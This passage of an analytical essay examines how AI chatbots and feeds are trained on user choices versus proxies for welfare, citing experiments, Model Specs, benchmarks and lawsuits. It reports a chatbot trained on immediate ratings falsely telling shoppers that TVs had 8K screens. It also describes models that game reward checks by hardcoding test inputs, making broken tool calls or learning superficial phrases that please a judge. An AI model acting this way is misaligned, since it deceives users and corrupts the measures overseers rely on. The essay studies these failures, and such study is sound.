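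Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether her purchase had the feature she wanted. A language model played both the customer and the rater, because putting real people through thousands of bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify. During training on immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose while the score for her actual outcome fell below zero. In one case, no television on sale had an 8K screen, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the other chatbot said that none did.

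The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether people returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why an ordinary A/B test would miss the problem. The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by about 0.05 SD. If that difference is real, a company would need about 6,300 people per version to detect it reliably, and it would then pick the worse chatbot.

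Training on later ratings also helped on tasks other than shopping. The chatbot's average score on a test of whether models make things up rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. The effect on sycophancy was small.

During training, a language model also simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulation is imperfect. If the simulator predicts what the product will be like without seeing what the chatbot said about it, its mistakes still add error to the ratings, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

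The outcome in this experiment was unusually simple, though. A product either had the feature or didn't, and the researchers had told participants what to want. If someone asks whether to leave her husband, the simulator would have to predict several years of her life under each decision and then assess which was better for her. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but would then face the delays and missing answers that make welfare data scarce.

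A system can also use predicted outcomes to decide when to recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes this for outings, where people spend time and money on travel whether or not they enjoy themselves. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 5 units to someone, the time and money needed to reach it are worth 4, and the system's estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of 2. The trip then has about a 69% chance of leaving her better off. A system that requires a 50% chance would recommend the restaurant, but one that requires 80% would recommend somewhere closer or nothing. A second rule withholds a suggestion if the person would probably do much better with her best alternative.

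The researchers tested these rules only on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the recommendation. But the idea would suit a video app at 1 a.m., when the best alternative may be sleep. The ranking formulas of X and Facebook compare posts only with one another, so they always put some post first, even if it will do little good.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

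Language models can score posts as well as simulate shoppers. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had GPT-4o read posts from people's X feeds and rate how strongly each one expressed 19 basic values, from 0 to 6. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes caring, tradition, pleasure and wealth. Each user gets a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and the system ranks posts by

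Score = Σᵢ (weightᵢ × expression of valueᵢ)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 4 points. One that scores 5 for caring and 4 for wealth gets 3, so it ranks lower.

GPT-4o's ratings were about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that several people had already labelled, its ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points.

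To test whether users could recognise the ranking, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 Americans pairs of feeds made from posts from their own X timelines. X had ranked one feed, and the other favoured a value that the person held strongly according to a questionnaire. Participants correctly picked out the value-based feed 76.1% of the time. Since guessing would be right half the time, they may have recognised only about 52% of the feeds and guessed the rest. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They picked the right feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight, but only 61.5% if they had changed more. Allowing for guessing in the same way, they may have recognised about 45% and 23% of the feeds, respectively.

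For people who could set all 19 weights, the order of posts in the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). X's ranking had featured pleasure and novelty most strongly. Nearly every value appeared more often in the new feeds, but the increase was about three and a half times as large for values concerned with other people's welfare as for values such as wealth and achievement.

None of this shows that anyone was better off. Each person used the feed in a single session, and the researchers measured only whether people could recognise it. The scores also describe what a post expresses rather than how it affects a reader, so a warm post about family life might score high for caring but make a lonely person feel worse. A score of 0 can mean that a post is unrelated to a value or contradicts it, so a feed set to favour tolerance could treat an intolerant rant and a weather report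 alike. The weights are also stated preferences, although they concern broad values rather than single posts.

### Written principles judged by a model

Developers can replace paid raters with a model that applies written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model also picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and these picks train the reward model. If one principle is to consider how the user will feel tomorrow, the model should pick the answer that tells our viewer to leave her phone in the kitchen. Liang and colleagues cite findings that training on AI feedback gives results similar to training on human feedback.

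Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not flatter users or optimise for engagement, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

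OpenAI's text is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A user so dependent on AI that she can no longer write to her boyfriend without help has lost some of that ability. The model should also approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't take a side just because it thinks the user wants to hear that side.

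Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec's warning that a model fails where people most need its abilities if it "optimizes for immediate approval". Under the Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For instance, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide "as a decision the ...".

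Both texts therefore rely on something close to informed preference. The main objection to this standard is that someone else has to infer what the person would want. OpenAI's text also addresses this, by having the model raise the consideration and leave the decision to the user. If our viewer hears the case for sleep and still asks for another video, the model shouldn't overrule her.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes that OpenAI's text consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed a section in which it asked its model to love humanity, along with what the company called style guidance. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do when values conflict.

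The companies disclose little about how they use these texts in training. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that the company trains its models to follow the Spec's principles. When it released the 2026 version, OpenAI said that its models didn't yet fully reflect the text, and that it was exploring new training methods and would share results later. Neither company has published how heavily it weights its text against other signals, such as users' reactions. That weight matters because OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025 even though its rules already prohibited sycophancy.

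### Answers that a computer or a doctor can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model using automatic checks instead of a judge of quality. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests, and rewards the model if the answer matches or the code passes. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where this training raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

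A model can still exploit such a reward. If the tests cover only five inputs, it can write code that recognises those five and fails on everything else. Cursor's model similarly made broken tool calls to avoid a penalty. But a well-made check doesn't reward flattery, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it.

Few questions about how to live have an answer that a program can check. Developers who train models on whatever is easy to check will therefore improve them faster at algebra than at advice about friendships. This is also a measurability bias, and it fits Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure. But it does not push models toward what people choose, because the reward does not depend on anyone's choices.

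Rubrics extend checking to questions without a single right answer. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful features, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Suppose someone who has slept for three hours asks whether she can drive to work, and a doctor has written these invented criteria:

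| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to drive if she feels sleepy | +8 | Yes |
| Asks how long she has been sleeping badly | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes |
| Recommends sleeping pills without asking about other medicines | −6 | Yes |

The answer scores 4 of a possible 15 points (8 + 2 − 6), or 27%. A user might have given it a thumbs up because it was clear and offered a solution.

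HealthBench is a test, but developers can use rubrics of this kind as a reward in training. A rubric can include dangers the user doesn't know about, which addresses Hausman's condition that a person be well informed. But the doctor who writes it doesn't know what happens to the patient. If she wrongly believes that a warning changes people's behaviour, the model will learn to give a useless warning. The criteria are also only as good as the medical evidence behind them, which is much stronger for drug interactions than for loneliness.

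### Testing for a flourishing life

Some benchmarks try to cover the whole of a good life. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the American company Gloo introduced in 2025, has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including health, close relationships, meaning and faith. Language models grade the answers to questions that have no fixed answer key. The benchmark combines scores with a geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, so a model with 90 in one area and 40 in another gets 60 for the pair instead of the ordinary average of 65. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100.

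Those scores compare what models write and don't show that the users of a high-scoring model flourish. Milli and colleagues follow a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing that lists five kinds of evidence for a measure's validity. A test's makers should check its content, its structure, how people think while taking it, whether its scores agree with other measures, and what happens when people use it to make decisions.

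The most convincing evidence for a benchmark of human flourishing would come from a trial that randomly assigned people to high-scoring or low-scoring models and compared their well-being some weeks later. This would be difficult, since even the month-long British trial of friendlier chatbots could have missed a small effect.

Without such a trial, the benchmark's makers decide which areas it covers. Gloo makes technology for churches and other religious organisations, and its benchmark gives faith the same standing as health. An atheist might consider a high score on faith a fault. The problem gets worse if developers train on the benchmark, because a model could learn to mention community and purpose in every answer to raise its score.

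### Is a written standard closer to welfare?

Scoring an answer against a written standard is now about as easy as logging a click. A language model can score any number of answers in seconds and link each score to a particular answer. Choices were attractive as a training signal for the same reasons. If developers train on whatever is easiest to record, AI judges may now lead them away from choices and toward written standards.

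Written standards have some advantages over a user's reaction. The judge applying them, like a paid rater, isn't the one tempted to watch another video, and the standards can require it to consider how the user is affected the next morning. A principle can also protect a minority. In the example of ten raters and a fasting plan, the rater with an eating disorder was outvoted, but a rule about eating disorders would apply however many people preferred the plan. Outsiders can also read the standards and object to them, while the preferences inside a reward model are hard to inspect.

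However, a judge that reads only the conversation has no information about what happened afterwards. In the shopping experiment, a language model acting as the rater still rewarded false claims about 8K screens, and showing it the outcome solved the problem.

Training against a judge, like training against any proxy, also selects for the judge's errors. If the text asks a chatbot to help people reflect, the chatbot might learn to end every answer by suggesting that the user sleep on it, as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. The judge might reward this even if no user reflected on anything.

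Written guidelines can also tell a model to serve people's preferences. The 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI says it prefers to put as many as possible at the lowest level, where a user can override them by the way she writes. Its stated aim is to avoid paternalism. OpenAI also gives companies that build on its models broad latitude to restrict users, on the grounds that overly restrictive products will be "less competitive in an open market". That argument relies on people's choices to keep companies from being too restrictive. In the 2026 version, style adapts to what people prefer, and faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. A model could therefore follow the Model Spec perfectly and still mostly give people what they ask for.

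The writers' own interests can also shape a text. One goal of the 2025 Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". This can help users, since a company that fears lawsuits over flattery has a reason to forbid it. But it can also make a model cautious for the company's sake, so that it sends someone to a doctor she can't afford, for example. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it hopes more people will "help shape" AI, and it invites feedback on the Spec. The company still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct its models, as Newsroom America reports.

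The other methods give this power to different people. In the value-based feeds, users set their own weights for 19 values that researchers chose. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake negotiate the standards. This would be fairer, but people can still agree on a mistaken view of what is good for them.

So conformity to a text is another proxy for welfare, and its quality depends largely on what the writers knew. Its main promise is that expensive evidence can be reused. A company can't run a three-week trial for every answer, but it could run one trial on sycophancy and write the result into a rule that a judge applies to billions of answers. This partly avoids the problems of delay and credit assignment, because researchers need to link a kind of answer to a change in people's lives only once. The company would still have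 to repeat the trial as its models changed, and the rule would fit some users badly. If the company never runs the trial, the judge will just as consistently apply a text that contains only its writers' opinions about what is good for people.

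## Is ease of measurement the cause, or do profit and principle explain it?

When a company has never run a trial on its users' welfare, an outsider can't tell whether it found the trial too difficult or didn't want to know the result. Developers may train on people's choices because choices are easy to record, because acting on them brings in revenue, because acting on them respects people's autonomy, or because they reveal more about what people want than people's own descriptions do.

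For most products, all four reasons lead developers to train on what people choose. The reasons lead to different results only in unusual cases, such as when an organisation doesn't sell attention or a company already has good data on a harm.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | Organisations that don't profit from clicks also use convenient proxies, and switch when someone gives them a better measure |
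| Revenue | Companies that have measured a harm leave it in place if removing it would reduce use |
| Autonomy | Companies give deliberate choices, such as a screen-time limit, priority over impulsive ones, and defer less to children |
| Information | Developers keep the choices that are good evidence of what people want and drop the others, even if both cost nothing to log |

### A health programme that predicted bills

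Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial software that one large teaching hospital used to find these patients. Nobody was selling the patients' attention, so watch time and clicks were not involved.

The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker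 Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software didn't use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, as a proxy for medical need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because they had more trouble getting to a doctor or trusted doctors less. A patient who can't take a morning off work for an appointment generates no bill, so the software treats her as healthy. Cost, like clicks, is a flawed measure because it depends on the options people had.

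Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
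| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Money partly explains the original choice of target, since the programme was meant in part to cut costs. But programmes like this one save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they spend more on routine care. An insurer that cared only about money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs, and the table shows that it would have found more of them that way. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also predicted total cost. Convenience explains this better than profit does, because insurance claims already contain an accurate figure for each patient's cost.

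Cost was convenient, but it wasn't much easier to record than illness, since the claims also listed diagnoses and emergency visits. Using total cost mainly saved the developers from deciding which illnesses to count and which hospital stays were preventable. Cost had also become the industry's standard measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it scored them on how well they predicted costs, so an algorithm built to predict illness would probably have scored worse.

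Doctors did little to correct the software. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer's response fits the explanation that ease of measurement was the cause. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include an improved version in a later release. The company probably had little revenue to lose by changing the target, and was willing to do so once shown the problem and a better measure.

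### The extra weight people give to numbers

A company can also have good evidence about welfare and neglect it because it isn't a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this with over 23,000 people. In one, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company, while the second had chances of 80% and 90%. Some people saw one or both of these chances in words, with a key explaining, for example, that "almost certain" meant 95%.

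The share who chose the first engineer didn't differ significantly when both facts were in words (33%) and when both were in numbers (28%). But 44% chose the first engineer when only the chance of advancing was given as a number, and 22% did when only the chance of staying was given as one.

The effect can cost people money. In another experiment, 1,000 people hired a stranger to answer trivia questions and earned a bonus for each one the stranger got right. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and a game about angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths score predicted trivia performance better, and people who saw it as a bar earned 6% less than people who saw it as a number.

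Chang and colleagues think this happens because numbers are easier to compare. Writing a score as 51/68 instead of 75/100 weakened the effect. The effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, and the analysts who decide whether to launch a product are probably among them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI let good test results outweigh a few testers' unease about a flattering chatbot.

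Test results are often more reliable than impressions, so giving them more weight can be reasonable. But in the experiments, the numbers and the words carried the same information, so people gave the numbers too much weight. The bias largely disappeared when both facts were numbers, which suggests that a company could reduce it simply by asking its testers to score their doubts from 0 to 100 and putting that score next to the A/B test results.

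### Harms that a company had measured

Difficulty of measurement can't explain why a company tolerates a harm it has already measured. In one fairly clear case from 2020, Facebook chose a weaker way of demoting "bad for the world" posts after a stronger one reduced visits. Recent lawsuits over children's use of social media may provide other examples.

In August 2026 lawyers for 29 US states told a federal jury in California that Meta had covered up internal research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety in a years-long effort to hook children, and that Meta replied that its safety practices were among the best in the industry. A whistleblower later testified that Mark Zuckerberg had ignored calls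 to prioritize children's safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*.

Meta settled about a week after the trial began, so the jury never decided whether the research showed what the states said it did. The company agreed to pay about $17 billion and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives $17.1 billion and 29 states, while *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states.

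Individual users have also sued. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman when she was a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta then settled another case before a trial due in November (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the science behind such verdicts, and that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as product defects.

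These cases are weaker evidence for the revenue explanation than Facebook's decision in 2020. The claims about Meta's research come from its opponents in court, and companies often settle just to avoid the risk of losing. Even if the research found what the states allege, a study of whole apps doesn't produce a score for each post, so engineers couldn't have trained the feed on it directly. But Meta could have acted on it in other ways, such as by turning off autoplay for teenagers at night.

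The cases are more useful for telling whether a company trains on users' choices for revenue or out of respect for their autonomy, because they concern children. Few people think a ten-year-old's choices deserve as much deference as an adult's, so a company that trained on choices out of respect for its users would have treated a child's late-night scrolling differently from an adult's. If Meta did try to hook children, respect for their autonomy wasn't its reason.

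If revenue is the main cause, the settlement should change what Meta does, since harming children now costs it money. But it could discourage research. The states used Meta's internal research against it, so another company might decide it is safer not to study whether its products harm users. Welfare data would then be scarce because companies feared losing revenue, but to outsiders it would look as if welfare were hard to measure.

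### What choices reveal that instructions leave out

Developers might also prefer choices because choices are better evidence. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with written instructions in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent received the person's choices, and another received the instructions. Each predicted that person's choices from 13 new pairs.

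The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the one with the instructions 71%. An agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. Just two past choices between lotteries that were hard to compare predicted about as well as the instructions.

The problem seems to be that people find their preferences hard to put into words. When an AI model wrote the instructions based on the person's choices, accuracy was 73%. People also had trouble telling which method worked better for them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% of people picked the more accurate one to act for them, which isn't significantly more than chance.

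Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who broke the standard rules of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so in the standard theory her preference shouldn't change. For each such reversal, accuracy was about four points lower when the agent had instructions, but less than three points lower when it had choices. An agent that has seen her choices can copy the reversal. Whether it should depends on whether she has a good reason for the reversal or is making a mistake, which a test of accuracy can't show.

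Ellis and Huang scored both agents against people's later choices rather than their welfare, so their experiment couldn't show that choices are the worse guide to what is good for someone. Our late-night viewer's record would probably predict her next bedtime better than the plan she makes at breakfast, because whatever kept her up last night may keep her up again. Ellis and Huang accept that when people are impatient in this way, it may be unclear what they truly prefer. Choosing between lotteries for small sums involves much less temptation than using a feed.

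If developers valued choices mainly as evidence of what is good for people, they would be selective about which choices they used. Twitter gave replies far more weight than likes, although likes matched users' values better and were just as easy to log. Revenue might explain this weighting, if replies bring people back.

### The case for deferring to users

The best argument for serving people's choices holds even when they choose badly. A woman who watches videos until 2 a.m. knows how her day went and what she has to do tomorrow, and the video company doesn't. If the company decides she should be asleep, it replaces her view of a good life with its own, and it may do this to a billion people at once. People disagree deeply about what makes a life good, and nobody has given a technology company the authority to settle the question.

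Aiming at welfare could also make a company harder to correct. If the viewer complains that the app keeps sending her to bed, a company that aims to serve her real interests can treat the complaint as another sign of poor judgement, while one that aims to serve her choices has to treat it as evidence of failure. A company with the power to overrule people for their own good could also use that power for its own benefit.

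But a company can't just follow people's choices, because those choices conflict. A company that trains on watch time counts the hours a viewer watches late at night but ignores the screen-time limit she set that morning. That is a judgement about what is good for her, even if the engineers thought they were only recording what she did. AI agents face the same problem. When people's past choices and written instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suspect the difference comes from how each company trains its models. If so, the developers' decisions affect which of a person's wishes the agent obeys.

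An anti-paternalist could answer that users should decide which of their choices count. Some people in the experiments described earlier did this by setting the values that ranked their feeds, and others by using a tool to limit their future phone use. But many people keep whatever setting they start with, as the employees with savings plans did, so the company's default would still matter a great deal. A default would at least be less intrusive than a lock, because anyone who disliked it could change it.

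Respect for autonomy is a much stronger reason not to overrule people than it is to train on everything they do. If a company left late-night viewing out of its training signal, a viewer could still watch until 2 a.m. The company would only stop using her late nights to find videos that keep her up later.

### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest cases are those where an organisation already has a better measure. The health software's manufacturer had little to lose and was willing to change its target, which suggests convenience had been the main obstacle. Facebook had something to lose in 2020 and chose the weaker fix, which suggests revenue mattered more. For most feeds and chatbots, use brings in revenue and nobody has a good measure of welfare, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. A feed run by a charity or a public broadcaster would be a useful test. If it also trained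 on clicks when a good welfare measure was available, revenue couldn't be the whole explanation.

Pricing can also distinguish the revenue explanation from ease of measurement. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from a subscriber who sends ten messages as from one who sends a thousand, and the second costs more to serve. The revenue explanation predicts that the company will try to keep subscribers but not to lengthen their conversations. If only ease of measurement mattered, the company would have no reason to prefer return visits to message counts, since it can log both automatically. OpenAI says it prefers return visits to time spent, which fits the revenue explanation better, though the company gives a different reason.

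Developers' growing use of written principles fits the ease-of-measurement explanation, since language models have made such principles easy to apply. But it doesn't rule out revenue as the cause, because developers haven't disclosed how much weight they give the principles.

The causes also strengthen one another. What is easy to measure depends partly on what companies have paid to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that private companies invest heavily in better ways to predict consumer behaviour. Clicks are easy to log because companies built systems to log them, and they could have spent some of that money following users' sleep or friendships over several years.

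The difficulty of measuring what is good for people in turn protects revenue. An employee who suspects that a new feature makes people lonely has only an impression to set against a precise count of daily users, and the experiments on numbers suggest that her colleagues will give the count too much weight. Belief in autonomy can make the problem harder to notice, because an engineer who thinks that watching a video proves people wanted it has no reason to ask them about it the next day. Choices do carry information, so training on them often improves a product, which makes it easier to overlook the cases where it does harm.

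Removing one cause might therefore change little. If viewing time stopped earning money, a company might still train on it out of convenience, as non-profit hospitals did with costs.
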